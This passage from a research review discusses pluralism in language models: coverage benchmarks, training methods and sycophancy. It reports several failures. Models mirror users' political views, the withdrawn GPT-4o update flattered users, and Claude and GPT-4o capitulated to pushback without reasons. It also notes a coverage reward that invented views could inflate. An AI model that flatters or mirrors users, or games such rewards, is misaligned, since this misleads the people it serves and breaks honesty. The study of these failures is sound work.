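Neither answer takes a side, but the first is hedged, and neither opponents nor supporters of assisted dying would find any of their own view in it. If you changed the topic in its opening words, it would work equally well for abortion or gun control, but the second answer would make no sense after the same change. Making the first answer longer wouldn't help if the extra sentences only repeated how sensitive the subject is.

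The second answer is still incomplete because it omits two positions from the earlier example of a voting cycle. Some people want assisted dying for any adult who asks, and some opponents object above all to officials deciding whose life is worth ending. To measure coverage, someone therefore has to start with a list of the views an answer ought to contain.

### Asking people whether an answer represents them

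Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, derived that list from survey participants. Their test, OvertonBench, has 15 questions about political disputes in the United States, such as gun control and free speech, and 45 about broader matters such as work, religion and family. The 1,208 participants resembled the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and party.

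Each participant took three questions. For each one, they wrote a short statement of their view, then rated how well each of eight language models' answers represented their perspective, from 1 ("not at all represented") to 5 ("fully represented"). They also voted agree, disagree or neutral on at least ten statements by other participants.

Software then grouped the participants who had voted alike, choosing the number of groups for each question. Each group represents one viewpoint, and an answer covers that viewpoint if the group rates the answer at least 4 on average. A model's score is the share of viewpoints it covers, averaged over the questions. A weighted version weights each group by its size. On gun control, for example, the software found six groups. If an answer satisfied only the supporters of stricter laws (61% of participants) and a group with a mixed position (5%), it would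 score 2/6 = 0.33, or about 0.66 with weighting.

| Answers from | Score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.417 | 0.530 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.404 | 0.440 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.397 | 0.519 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.397 | 0.492 |
| o4-mini | 0.393 | 0.486 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.387 | 0.442 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.384 | 0.484 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.350 | 0.429 |
| All eight models combined | 0.687 | 0.768 |

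(The eight individual scores include a small statistical adjustment for differences between questions.)

All eight models are now old, but their results are still informative. On average they covered about 39% of the viewpoints, and nearly a third of the viewpoints were not covered by any of the eight. An answer that satisfied only the largest group on each question would have a weighted score of 0.524, and only DeepSeek V3 scored higher. The ranking also depends on the topic, since o4-mini had the highest scores on the political questions but the lowest weighted score on the others. Meta said it wanted Llama 4 to articulate both sides of contentious issues, but the model scored slightly below its predecessor.

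The unweighted scores depend on some very small groups. About 60 people answered each question, and the software divided them into an average of 7.1 groups on the broader questions and 9.6 on the political ones. On a question about Russia as an ally, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered four of the eight groups, but those four made up only 6.8% of participants, or about one person per group. A group of one counts as covered with a single rating of 4, and it is doubtful that one person's voting pattern amounts to a viewpoint. The weighted score is less affected by such small groups and seems the better guide.

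Poole-Dayan and colleagues also compared their results with an earlier study in which people judged the political slant of models' answers. Across the seven models and 15 questions shared by both studies, models that seemed more neutral tended to cover fewer viewpoints (a correlation of −0.41). This is consistent with the difference between hedging and coverage, since a generic answer can seem neutral while leaving out most people's views. But with only seven models, a correlation of this size could easily be due to chance.

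Surveys are slow and expensive, so the researchers tried replacing the participants with a language model. Gemini 2.5 Pro read what a participant had written and their ratings of other answers, then predicted the missing rating. Its average error was 0.66 points, compared with 0.70 for averaging the person's other ratings, so Gemini added little information about individuals. Its scores for whole models were closer to the human ones, with a rank correlation of 0.88, although it scored Claude 3.7 Sonnet's coverage of the political questions at 0.33, compared with 0.23 from participants' ratings. Yang and colleagues describe a related test, PluralEval, which extracts its list of opinions from natural crowd discussions and has a model judge which of them an answer expresses.

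### Building a model that covers the window

The simplest method is to ask for several perspectives in the prompt. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) reports that this often produces a rigid template ("on one hand", "on the other", "therefore") and doesn't reliably improve coverage. The paper proposes dividing the work among several models instead. The researchers fine-tuned six copies of Mistral-7B, a small open model, on news and social media posts from the political left, center and right. Each copy comments on the user's question, and a larger model merges the comments into one answer. The larger model needs no retraining, so the method works with commercial models that outsiders can't modify. Developers can add a missing community's view by training another small model.

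The researchers measured coverage with a dataset that lists the values at stake in each of its situations, and a language model checked how many of those values an answer reflected. With the two larger models they studied most closely, the merged answers had 27.8% and 50.3% higher coverage than answers from the best alternative method. Five human annotators and GPT-4 also chose the merged answers as more pluralistic more often than the alternatives' answers.

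The method is limited by its choice of communities. Wu and Bodhwani point out that merging the comments cannot recover a perspective that none of the component models has. For example, models trained on left, center and right sources might leave out a disability activist's objection to assisted dying, because it doesn't belong to any of the three. Every answer also requires seven models, which makes the method slower and more expensive.

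Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, train a single model to do the whole job. The model first lists perspectives, then summarizes them for the user. Its reward is approximately

1.5 × coverage + 0.3 × uniqueness + a format bonus of up to 0.2

Each training prompt comes with a reference list of perspectives. A smaller model matches each perspective in the answer to at most one reference perspective. Coverage is the share of reference perspectives that are matched. Uniqueness is the share of the answer's perspectives that remain after merging near-duplicates. A consistent layout earns the format bonus, and repetition cancels it.

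Suppose the reference list has five perspectives. An answer that lists five distinct perspectives, four of which match the list, scores 1.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 = 1.7. If its fifth perspective repeated another, it would score 1.2 + 0.24 + 0 = 1.44. For each prompt, the model writes several answers, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

Fu and colleagues took their training data from ValuePrism, a large collection of social situations. A language model wrote the collection's perspectives and people then reviewed them, though Fu and colleagues call them "human reference perspectives". They tested the trained models on held-out situations from the same collection, measuring how far each answer implied the reference perspectives. They also used OvertonBench's questions, but with Gemini 2.5 Flash in place of human raters, so those scores aren't comparable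 with the ones above.

| Model | Held-out situations (0–100) | OvertonBench questions (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted for several views | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained for coverage | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted for several views | 39.2 | 0.441 |
| Modular Pluralism | 39.2 | 0.389 |

Training clearly helped on both tests. A small model with 8 billion parameters beat GPT-5.4 by a wide margin on the held-out situations but fell slightly behind it on OvertonBench's questions, so some of its advantage on the first test probably comes from learning which perspectives ValuePrism tends to list.

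The uniqueness term mattered despite its small weight. When a smaller model was trained without it, answers kept getting longer as training went on. On prompts with ten reference perspectives, the share of distinct perspectives fell from 98% to 90%, and coverage did not improve.

### Coverage without validity

A model can raise its coverage simply by listing more views, including some that nobody holds. Wu and Bodhwani therefore want developers to report two numbers:

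coverage = supported views in the answer / all supported views

validity = supported views in the answer / all views in the answer

A supported view is one that people hold or regard as defensible. Fu and colleagues' reward includes coverage but not validity. In the example above, if the answer with four matches out of five added five more distinct perspectives that match nothing, its reward would stay at 1.7 while its validity fell from 80% to 40%. The trained models' answers settled at a stable length, so the models don't seem to have exploited this much, but the reward doesn't discourage it. OvertonBench has the same gap. Participants rate only whether an answer represents their own perspective, so adding a claim that no participant believes doesn't lower the answer's score.

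To calculate validity, a developer needs to know which views have support. Wu and Bodhwani recommend that datasets record who proposed each view, who judged it defensible and where those judges disagreed. They also want people to check automated judges, especially on views the judging model may have limited information about.

### What a forced choice hides

A person may accept several answers to the same question. Chua and colleagues, who had Malaysian participants judge three answers to each prompt separately, give the year of Malaysia's independence as an example. The Federation of Malaya gained independence in 1957 and joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963. If a rater has to choose between the two dates, the training data will record one of them as worse. An answer that gives both and explains the difference would serve everyone better.

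In 225 of the study's 321 judgments (70%), the participant accepted more than one answer. The cost of keeping a single winner appears when the researchers count the results in two ways:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts it wins if only the top answer counts | 57 | 36 | 14 |
| Prompts where at least two of three judges accept it | 79 | 80 | 73 |

Answer C looks marginal by the first count but almost as widely acceptable as the others by the second. Chua and colleagues conclude that a forced choice can create the appearance of the agreement that RLHF assumes, because it always produces a winner.

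That is a fair criticism of the format, but the table exaggerates the effect. In 44 of the 107 prompts, two or more answers tied for first place, and an arbitrary rule picked the winner. As noted earlier, random acceptance could also produce this much overlap. On a stricter count, all three judges accepted at least two answers in 21% of prompts, only slightly more than the 18% or so that random acceptance at the same overall rate would give. The answers may be partly responsible. The researchers wanted one to agree, one to disagree and one to balance, but on sensitive prompts the models sometimes wrote similar, hedged answers.

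People can also accept an answer without feeling represented by it. Both camps might accept the evasive reply on assisted dying, since it contains nothing to object to. OvertonBench's question about whether people feel represented is the better test of whether an answer covers their views.

### Who draws the window

Someone must decide which views are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying a population, grouping the responses and keeping those with a minimum level of support. Experts could decide instead, but that would be hard for the enormous range of questions users ask. The survey's results would depend heavily on the threshold. The mixed position on gun control, held by about 5% of participants, would count as reasonable at a threshold of 4% but not at 6%.

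The window also varies by place and time. OvertonBench reflects what Americans thought in 2025, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues warn against treating its scores as universal. A developer who used it to tune a model for Malaysia would be applying American limits there. Wu and Bodhwani looked for research that measured Overton pluralism separately for different countries or social groups and found none that met their criteria. They propose asking several well-sampled groups which views on a question they consider relevant or defensible. A model could then report which views have support across groups and which have it mainly in one.

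A window based on current opinion also favors established views. In the early nineteenth century, a survey of acceptable opinion in almost any country would have excluded the view that women should vote. Sorensen and colleagues' definition could still admit an unpopular view like that on the basis of evidence.

Developers already limit through training which views a model will argue for, and a model can't present a view fairly if its training keeps it from arguing for that view at all. *POW* (2025), an audit of the political positions that language models will argue for, found that most models argued readily for left-liberal positions, including fairly extreme ones. Most would not or could not argue for authoritarian positions of the left or right, or for positions that combine right-wing economics with social liberalism. The range differed between developers and between versions. In Meta's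 Llama series, it grew from version 2 to version 4, eventually covering about half of the audit's political map.

This brings back the problem of who gets a vote, which Overton pluralism seemed to avoid. But the problem matters less here, because a group only has to meet the threshold for its view to be included, and 45 users out of 100 would meet any plausible threshold.

### False balance

If an answer gives two paragraphs to a claim with strong evidence and two to a claim with hardly any, readers may think the claims are equally well supported. This is called false balance, a common complaint about news reporting. Equal space is also impractical when there are many views. On defunding the police, OvertonBench's software found 17 groups among roughly 60 people, and an answer with a paragraph for each would be too long.

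Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support or certainty each view has. For this to work, the model has to report evidence and popularity separately, not combine them into a single "support" number for each view. It should report the evidence on factual matters, such as whether safeguards have failed in places where assisted dying is legal. On the question of value, it can report how opinion divides. But a view isn't right just because 61% of people hold it, and quoting the figure could push undecided readers toward the majority.

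Sorensen and colleagues noted in 2024 that models were poor at expressing certainty. Yang and colleagues cite a later finding that models are better at stating how opinion divides than at reproducing that division in their answers. This makes one half of the remedy, telling users how opinion divides, more practical, but it doesn't show that models can judge the strength of the evidence on each side.

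### Feedback that favors confident answers

Sorensen and colleagues expect RLHF to encourage Overton-pluralistic answers only to the extent that users prefer them, and many users may not. Someone who asks whether assisted dying should be legal may want a clear answer, ideally the one they already believe. In the two-camp example, For scores about 0.13 points above Both when the comparisons are pooled. If a model initially gives the two answers equally often, then after training at β = 10 it gives For nearly four times as often as Both. At β = 100 it almost never gives Both. Even a model carefully trained to present every reasonable view could stop doing so after a later round of training on user feedback.

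This outcome isn't inevitable. Lake and colleagues found that tuned models presented both sides more often than untuned ones, so the feedback behind those models can't have penalized two-sided answers heavily. But the researchers mostly counted whether an answer to a simple yes-or-no question included both positions, a test that Poole-Dayan and colleagues consider too unrealistic for a benchmark. Pooling can even favor compromise answers when enough users like them.

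A developer could preserve this behavior by rewarding coverage directly, as Fu and colleagues do, or by telling paid raters to value it, but either method would override what some users want. Fu and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 rated their trained models' answers higher on qualities such as helpfulness and clarity than answers from the same models with prompting alone. Those ratings are weak evidence of how users who hold strong opinions on the question and want a verdict would judge the answers.

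### When the model has to act

Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that presenting every reasonable view requires long answers, so the design does not suit multiple-choice questions or a voice assistant with ten seconds to reply. A more serious problem is that some tasks require the model to act. Suppose a charity uses a model to award small grants, and a hospice that campaigns against assisted dying applies for one. The model can summarize every view of the application in a note to the trustees, but it must still pay the grant or refuse it. Wu and Bodhwani accept that combining preferences into one choice is useful in such cases. The model would need a voting rule, an instruction from the trustees or a fixed principle to decide, and the list of reasonable views would at most inform that decision.

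## Models that drift toward the views of whoever uses them

In each of these designs, a developer first decides what the model should do on disputed questions. But a model can also come to tell each user what that user already believes, without anyone choosing this. The earlier calculations left out this possibility because all 100 users in the two-camp example sent the same prompt. Real prompts often reveal who is asking. For example, one person writes that her father spent his last weeks begging to die, and another asks how to answer "the euthanasia lobby".

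### How a cue changes the training target

The reward r(x, y) depends on the prompt x as well as the answer y. If the camps word their prompts differently, the reward model can learn to score the same answer differently for each camp's prompts. Little disagreement then remains among similar prompts, because the people who send them mostly prefer the same answer.

Suppose 90% of users who write a certain phrase favor legalization, and users judge the answers to their own prompts. If For and Against are the only options, the fitted score gap between them on prompts with that phrase is ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9 = 2.20, compared with 0.20 on prompts with no cue. If the starting model is neutral, the tuned model gives For and Against answers to prompts with the phrase in a ratio of 9^β to 1.

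| Users with this kind of prompt who prefer For | Score gap | For at β = 2 | For at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% (no cue) | 0.20 | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 69% | 98% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 99% | almost 100% |
| 10% | −2.20 | 1% | almost 0% |

Mild optimization is enough to make the model tell each camp its own view if the model has a strong cue to which camp a user belongs to. Strong optimization has the same effect even when the cue is weak, such as a phrase only slightly more common in one camp.

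Now suppose every prompt contains a cue to the user's camp, and each cue is right 90% of the time. For 55 of the 100 users to be supporters, about 56 of the prompts must point toward For. At β = 2, the model argues For in 56% of conversations, and 89% of users get the answer they prefer, compared with 55% if it always argued For. Mirroring users satisfies more of them than any single answer, so training that rewards satisfaction tends toward it.

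Including "Both" as an answer doesn't prevent this drift. If 90% of the users with a cue rank the answers "For", "Both", "Against" and the rest rank them in reverse, a model that started with all three equally likely will, at β = 2, answer "For" 96% of the time and "Both" 4% of the time. Without a cue, it would answer "Both" 33% of the time.

### Early evidence

Researchers observed this behavior before they had a theory of it. In 2022, Perez and colleagues published tests of whether a model's answers on politics, philosophy and language research match the user's opinion. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) ran these tests on Google's PaLM models. Larger models repeated the user's view more often than smaller ones, and tuning the models to follow instructions increased this further.

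In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues examined whether human feedback could be a cause of sycophancy. They described pairs of answers by 23 features and estimated how well each predicted which answer people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors, though not always the best.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) narrows that finding. In three preference datasets, preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Preference data therefore seem to reward agreement in some places without rewarding flattery in general. That may still be enough to produce mirroring, since the calculation above applies to each kind of prompt separately.

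### When training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when optimization increases agreement. They are mainly interested in users who state a false belief, but their central theorem applies to any feature that an answer either has or lacks. Let p be the share of the starting model's answers that agree with the user. Let m₁ be the average of exp(βr) over those answers, and m₀ the average over the others. If training reaches the exact optimum, the share of agreeing answers changes by

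p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where Z is the average of exp(βr) over all answers and is always positive. Agreement therefore increases exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. When β is small, this simply means that agreeing answers have the higher average reward.

When β is larger, a few very high scores can reverse the result. Suppose the starting model agrees with the user half the time, and every answer that corrects the user scores 1. Answers that agree score 3 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.3. At β = 0.5, training lowers agreement from 50% to 45%. At β = 2, it raises agreement to 85%, because the exponential gives most of the weight to the rare answers that score 3. A developer who tested only low values of β would wrongly conclude that the reward model was safe.

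Models are especially likely to drift on disputed questions because of the factor p(1 − p). If the starting model is sure of a fact, it almost never endorses the error, so p is close to 0 and training has little to amplify. A model that can argue either side of assisted dying may have a p close to 0.5, where the factor is largest.

The reward gap comes from people's comparisons. Shapira and colleagues take all the pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other doesn't, and average the log-odds that people prefer the agreeing one. If the average is positive and people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model will favor agreement on average. This bias can be positive for prompts from users on both sides of a debate, so a dataset with equal numbers from each side can still teach a model to agree with everyone.

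They suggest that raters might prefer agreement because a supportive answer seems kinder, even if they don't share the user's belief, or because they do share it. The second reason should matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, and they conjecture that such feedback produces more sycophantic models than feedback from independent raters. They haven't tested this, but it fits the calculation above. Paid raters who judge other people's prompts would split 55 to 45 on assisted dying whichever side wrote the prompt, unless they deliberately rewarded agreement with the prompt's author.

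For their main test, the researchers added a mistaken suggestion from the user to factual questions, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". They generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the answers endorsing the mistake scored higher on average.

They then optimized against the reward models in another way, by sampling several answers to each prompt from a model and keeping the one with the highest score. As the theory predicts, sampling more answers made the chosen answer more likely to endorse the mistake on prompts where the scores favored agreement, and less likely on the others. This is good evidence for the mechanism. However, the reward models favored correction on most prompts, so optimization doesn't produce sycophancy everywhere. All the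 questions also had correct answers, whereas a disputed question has none for a reward model to favor.

As a remedy, Shapira and colleagues look for the policy that stays as close as possible to ordinary RLHF's result without agreeing with users more often than the starting model did. They prove that subtracting a penalty from the reward of every agreeing answer achieves this. The penalty for a prompt is

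(1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀)

or zero if this is negative. In the example with the 90% cue, it works out at 2.20, exactly the score gap, and the model goes back to arguing For and Against equally often. That stops the mirroring but leaves advice by lottery.

The correction also leaves any sycophancy already in the starting model, because it only prevents an increase. It requires software that detects agreement, and the researchers acknowledge that neutrality can be hard to distinguish from a soft endorsement. They propose the penalty only for false beliefs and haven't trained a language model with it, though they cite earlier work in which a cruder penalty reduced sycophancy. Extending the penalty to disputed questions would mean treating agreement with the user as suspect even when the user's view is reasonable.

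### The GPT-4o rollback

The best-documented case in a commercial product is the ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. The company finished releasing the update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it was clear that the model was behaving badly. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

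The thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal was one of several changes, including changes to memory and fresher data, that had each looked beneficial separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favor agreeable answers. Those ratings come from the same people who wrote the prompts, and Shapira and colleagues expect sycophancy to be greatest in that case.

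OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. The model did well on the standard tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the reaction of a small share of users in a trial, which went well. Such trials partly measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model trained to earn those ratings would be expected to do well on them, so the trial was a poor check for sycophancy.

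OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It also said that with 500 million weekly users, "a single default can't capture every preference", and promised more ways for people to adjust the model's behavior.

The episode supports the claim that users' feedback can make a model more agreeable, but the evidence is limited. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish separate tests of each change. Neither account mentions political opinions, so it is unclear whether the update also changed what the model told supporters and opponents of assisted dying.

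### Testing models with political cues

Researchers test whether a model's stances shift by asking it the same question with different information about the user. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, did this with ChatGPT running GPT-4o. They invented a Republican and a Democratic user and gave ChatGPT each user's positions on gun rights, abortion, diversity programs and vaccination, without naming a party. They supplied the positions either through ChatGPT's custom instructions, where users describe themselves, or through its memory of earlier chats. They then asked eight questions on other subjects in new chats and compared the answers with those for a user with no stated views.

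The clearest differences came from open questions about what to do. When the Republican with custom instructions asked for three ways to improve America, ChatGPT's suggestions included finishing the country's border barriers. The Democrat's list included clean energy and climate action. Neither user had mentioned immigration or energy, so ChatGPT apparently inferred a whole political outlook from four positions. Answers about the effects of climate change were similar for everyone, and the choice of news stories showed no political pattern.

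The study's numerical results are weaker. The researchers measured how many distinct words two answers shared, as a fraction of all the distinct words in either. The Democratic answers were closer to the neutral ones (0.31 and 0.32 on average) than the Republican answers were (0.25 and 0.26). But the two sets of Republican answers, one from memory and one from custom instructions, overlapped by only 0.23, slightly less than the Republican and Democratic answers did (0.24). Shared vocabulary therefore doesn't demonstrate political tailoring here. Most questions also had only one answer per condition, so chance could easily have affected the scores.

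In a much larger study, *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on ten contentious topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. They define ideological mimicry as a shift toward the political position a prompt conveys. They scored each answer's stance on a five-point scale and changed one kind of signal at a time.

| Signal | Example of the two versions | Average difference in stance |
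|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants" | 0.74 |
| Premise | Immigration helps the economy grow, or puts pressure on public services | 1.14 |
| Stated ideology | The user is liberal, or conservative | 0.61 to 1.48, depending on the model |

Changing only the wording reversed which side a model supported in 16.9% of comparisons for the seven open-weight models and 4.2% for the three commercial ones. The premise figure doesn't only measure changes in a model's position on the policy, since the model may instead be responding to the claim in the question.

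The results for stated ideology are the most relevant to mirroring. The researchers wrote 2,700 short biographies that varied the user's ideology, race, gender, age and education, and followed each with neutral survey questions. Ideology had by far the largest effect in every model analyzed, and the other characteristics made little difference. Answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 1.48 points for Qwen 3.6 27B, 0.83 for Command A, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.61 for Claude Haiku 5.5. The researchers excluded Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from this part because it gave usable answers to only 59% of the prompts, and it failed to answer more often when the user was conservative.

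These effects are consistent but fall far short of complete mirroring. A model that fully supported one side for liberals and the other for conservatives would show a gap of 4 points, so the measured gaps are 15% to 37% of the maximum. They could also overstate what happens in ordinary use, because a model given a biography and then a survey question may take this as a request to guess how that person would answer. On the other hand, each test was a single exchange, and real users reveal more about themselves over months of conversation. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also point out that they can't tell which stage of training causes the shifts. Models may have learned from ordinary text, before anyone rated an answer, that people who write "illegal immigrants" tend to receive certain kinds of reply.

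### When opposed users choose different models

In the cases so far, both camps use the same model. If they choose different ones, each model may drift toward its own users' views even when prompts reveal nothing about the user. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible feedback loop in which people choose models partly by politics, each model learns from its own users, and the growing difference between models influences later choices.

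The first step relies on an earlier experiment that members of the same team ran with 1,884 Americans. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, from Anthropic. This held even when participants earned money for accurate answers. In a later round, 71% returned to a model they had already preferred.

The new experiment tests the second step. The researchers took the 500 multiple-choice questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most from Pew Research Center surveys, and a language model wrote eight answers to each. Fifty simulated users then each compared two of the answers, always preferring the one with the most support in their party to the one with the least. The researchers used direct preference optimization to train two copies of the model, one on comparisons from a group that was 90% Democrats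 and the other on comparisons from a group that was 90% Republicans.

When the parties want opposite answers to a question, an audience split 90 to 10 produces a score gap of ln 9, the same as the 90% cue above. Two models tuned to separate audiences can therefore come to favor different answers, just as a single model does when the cue in its prompt changes.

The researchers compared the two copies on 160 new questions on which the parties differed widely. In an exploratory test, they also trained a single model on equal feedback from both parties, labeling every prompt with the user's party. The table shows the share of new questions on which the answers differed.

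| Model | Two copies with opposed audiences | One copy, Democratic or Republican label |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.9% | about 3–4% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1% | about 19–24% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.6% | inconsistent across prompt formats |

The first column averages five complete training runs. In every run, the copy with the Democratic audience gave answers that were more popular with Democrats, on average, than the other copy's answers. Some of the individual differences were probably random, but the researchers didn't train two copies on the same audience to measure how many. Lighter training reduced the share of answers that differed between the copies to 3.1% for Qwen and 3.8% for Mistral.

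The copies' differences could carry over to subjects left out of training. When the researchers removed all the questions on one area, such as foreign policy, from the training set, the Qwen copies still differed on 34% to 40% of the questions in that area, depending on the prompt format. Those differences still followed party lines overall. The effect was weaker and less consistent in the other two models.

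The party labels are the clearest possible cue, so by the earlier calculation they should produce nearly complete mirroring. Yet even Mistral changed its answer on less than a quarter of the questions. The calculation describes the exact optimum on familiar prompts, while these models were trained briefly and tested on new questions. Törnberg and colleagues note that Mistral adapted more to labels and Qwen more to its overall audience, which suggests that mirroring within one model might reduce the pressure for separate models to diverge. The test can't establish this because it used only one training run per model.

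In a further test on a smaller Qwen model, pooling the feedback made the copies differ much less. With entirely separate audiences, they differed on 31.9% of questions. This fell to 16.9% when half of each copy's feedback came from the general population, and to 3.8% when all of it did. But pooling again gives opposed users a single score, and the researchers acknowledge that someone must then decide whose preferences define the shared target. Pooling is also harder to arrange between competing companies than within one.

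To study the whole spiral, they simulated 5,000 users and four models on a political scale from −1 to 1. Users tend to choose the model closest to their own position. After each round, a model at position z whose users average f moves to

z + η(f − z) − λz

where η sets how strongly the model responds to its users and λ pulls it back toward the center. If its audience stayed the same, the model would settle at f × η/(η + λ). In the simulation, an audience that was 90% from one camp would average 0.32 from the center. With the researchers' main settings (η = 0.05, λ = 0.01), its model would settle at 0.27. Raising λ to 0.05 would hold it at 0.16.

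In the main simulation, small initial differences between the models grew, and each model's audience became more one-sided. The growth largely disappeared when the researchers shuffled the feedback so that models no longer learned from their own users. It also depended on how much users cared about political fit, and the human experiment was consistent both with levels of concern that produce this growth and with levels that don't. Nobody has tested the simulation's assumption that users respond to the differences that training creates.

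The experiment's main weakness is its simulated users. Within each party, every user preferred the same answer, so the feedback was far more uniform than real people's. The 90/10 split is also deliberately extreme. In the human experiment, the parties' choices differed by at most about 20 percentage points, which would give each of two models an audience split about 60/40 if the parties were equally large. A 60/40 split could still matter under strong optimization, as the table of cues shows, but the researchers didn't train models on one. The result shows that one-sided audiences can make models diverge, but not that commercial models are diverging now.

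### Is agreement a bigger problem than coverage?

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* that the main failure of models trained with RLHF is agreeing with whoever is using them, rather than covering too few views, and that researchers have been measuring the wrong thing. Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism all judge a model by a set of possible answers, but a user sees one answer, which depends on what that user has already said.

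The two-camp example supports their distinction. The mirroring model described above argued For in 56% of conversations, almost exactly matching the population, but 89% of users heard their own side. A test of distributional pluralism that didn't account for who was asking would give that model an excellent score.

The proposed Pluralistic Repair Score measures how a model behaves when a user pushes back. The model should acknowledge that its perspective is partial, name the tension with other reasonable views, and change its position only for a reason, such as new evidence or a value it hadn't considered, and not because the user insists. The score multiplies the marks for these three criteria, so an answer that fails any of them scores 0.

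The test used 198 two-turn conversations on subjects such as health, money and relationships. In each one, the user makes a claim while asking for guidance, then insists on a stronger version without adding any argument. Three independent annotators judged the replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved toward the user's position in 73.2% of conversations. Among the replies that changed position, the annotators judged 18.4% principled and 49.1% plain capitulation. GPT-4o, tested on 100 of the conversations, moved toward the user in 81.4%, with 11.2% of its changes judged principled and 62.3% capitulation.

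That is a lot of capitulation, but the figures need careful reading. By design, the user's claim was broadly correct in a third of the conversations, and moving toward the user may be an improvement in those. The annotators also had to record capitulation whenever the reason for a change was unclear, which raises the capitulation figure. Claude's average repair score of 0.21 is hard to reconcile with the score's definition. A reply can score above 0 only if it marks its perspective as partial, and only 11.6% of the second replies did so. If all 198 conversations counted, the average couldn't exceed 0.116.

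The study also can't show that agreement is a worse problem than poor coverage, because it didn't measure coverage. Poole-Dayan and colleagues did, and found large gaps in models' answers to general questions. Agreement with the reader is unlikely to explain those gaps. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also found that models' answers shifted when users stated their ideology, but the shifts were well short of total agreement. The evidence supports treating agreement and poor coverage as separate faults that a model can have at the same time.

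Vishwarupe and colleagues are also pessimistic about training, because they think ratings from users who want agreement will always reward giving in. This argument is strongest for feedback from the user in the conversation. Independent raters who see the whole exchange could mark down a model for changing its position without a reason, but they would have to agree on what counts as a reason. The researchers worry that a standard written by academics would exclude reasons that other people accept, such as personal experience.

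Their most practical suggestion is to add a second turn to existing tests of coverage. A tester could ask whether assisted dying should be legal, check that the answer gives the case for each side, and then have the user reply, "I've watched someone die in pain, so don't tell me there's another side." The model's second answer could reasonably be gentler and take the experience seriously, but to pass, it would still have to include the case against legalization in a form that opponents would recognize.

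## Giving each user a model tuned to that user

Mirroring can happen unintentionally, but some researchers want developers to adapt models to individual users deliberately. Ziems and colleagues class this personalization as a form of steerable pluralism, in which a model answers from a chosen perspective. In the two-camp example, a personalized model would argue for assisted dying to the 55 supporters and against it to the 45 opponents, so all 100 users would get their first choice.

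Sorensen and colleagues require steering to be faithful. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), a study of how models make decisions for organizations, takes this to mean that a model must adopt the policy itself, not just imitate its results. In one area it covered, models were about equally accurate in their final decisions even though they differed widely in how well they followed an organization's way of deciding. A model asked for a Catholic view of assisted dying could reach the expected conclusion for reasons that few Catholics would recognize, and a test of its conclusions wouldn't reveal this.

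### The argument for personal models

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) makes a strong case for personalization, starting with the claim that pooled training serves an average user who may not exist. If 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats, the trained model will be direct, and the 40% lose out. They may also be in the minority on formality or level of detail. If there were ten such traits, unrelated to each other and each with a 60% majority, a model that followed every majority would match only 0.6% of users on all ten.

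Gârbacea also argues that personalization helps people with minority preferences without making anyone else worse off. Under majority capture, the 45 opponents of assisted dying get the answer they like least. With personalization, they get Against, and the 55 supporters still get For.

The third argument, based on autonomy, is that users should be free to choose a language model's outlook instead of having the dominant one imposed on them. Adults who want advice on assisted dying can already choose between a priest and a humanist counselor, and most would object if a company assigned everyone the same one.

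One objection to personalized models is that hundreds of millions of people already use models trained on pooled feedback and seem satisfied. Gârbacea replies that these users have no personalized model to compare with, and that high average satisfaction can hide a badly served minority. The paper also cites improvements of 15–30% on LaMP, a benchmark for personalized text generation. Those gains show that models can learn a person's habits, but they are weaker evidence that personalization helps on disputed questions, where it is unclear whether giving people the answer they prefer is an improvement.

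### Chosen and inferred perspectives

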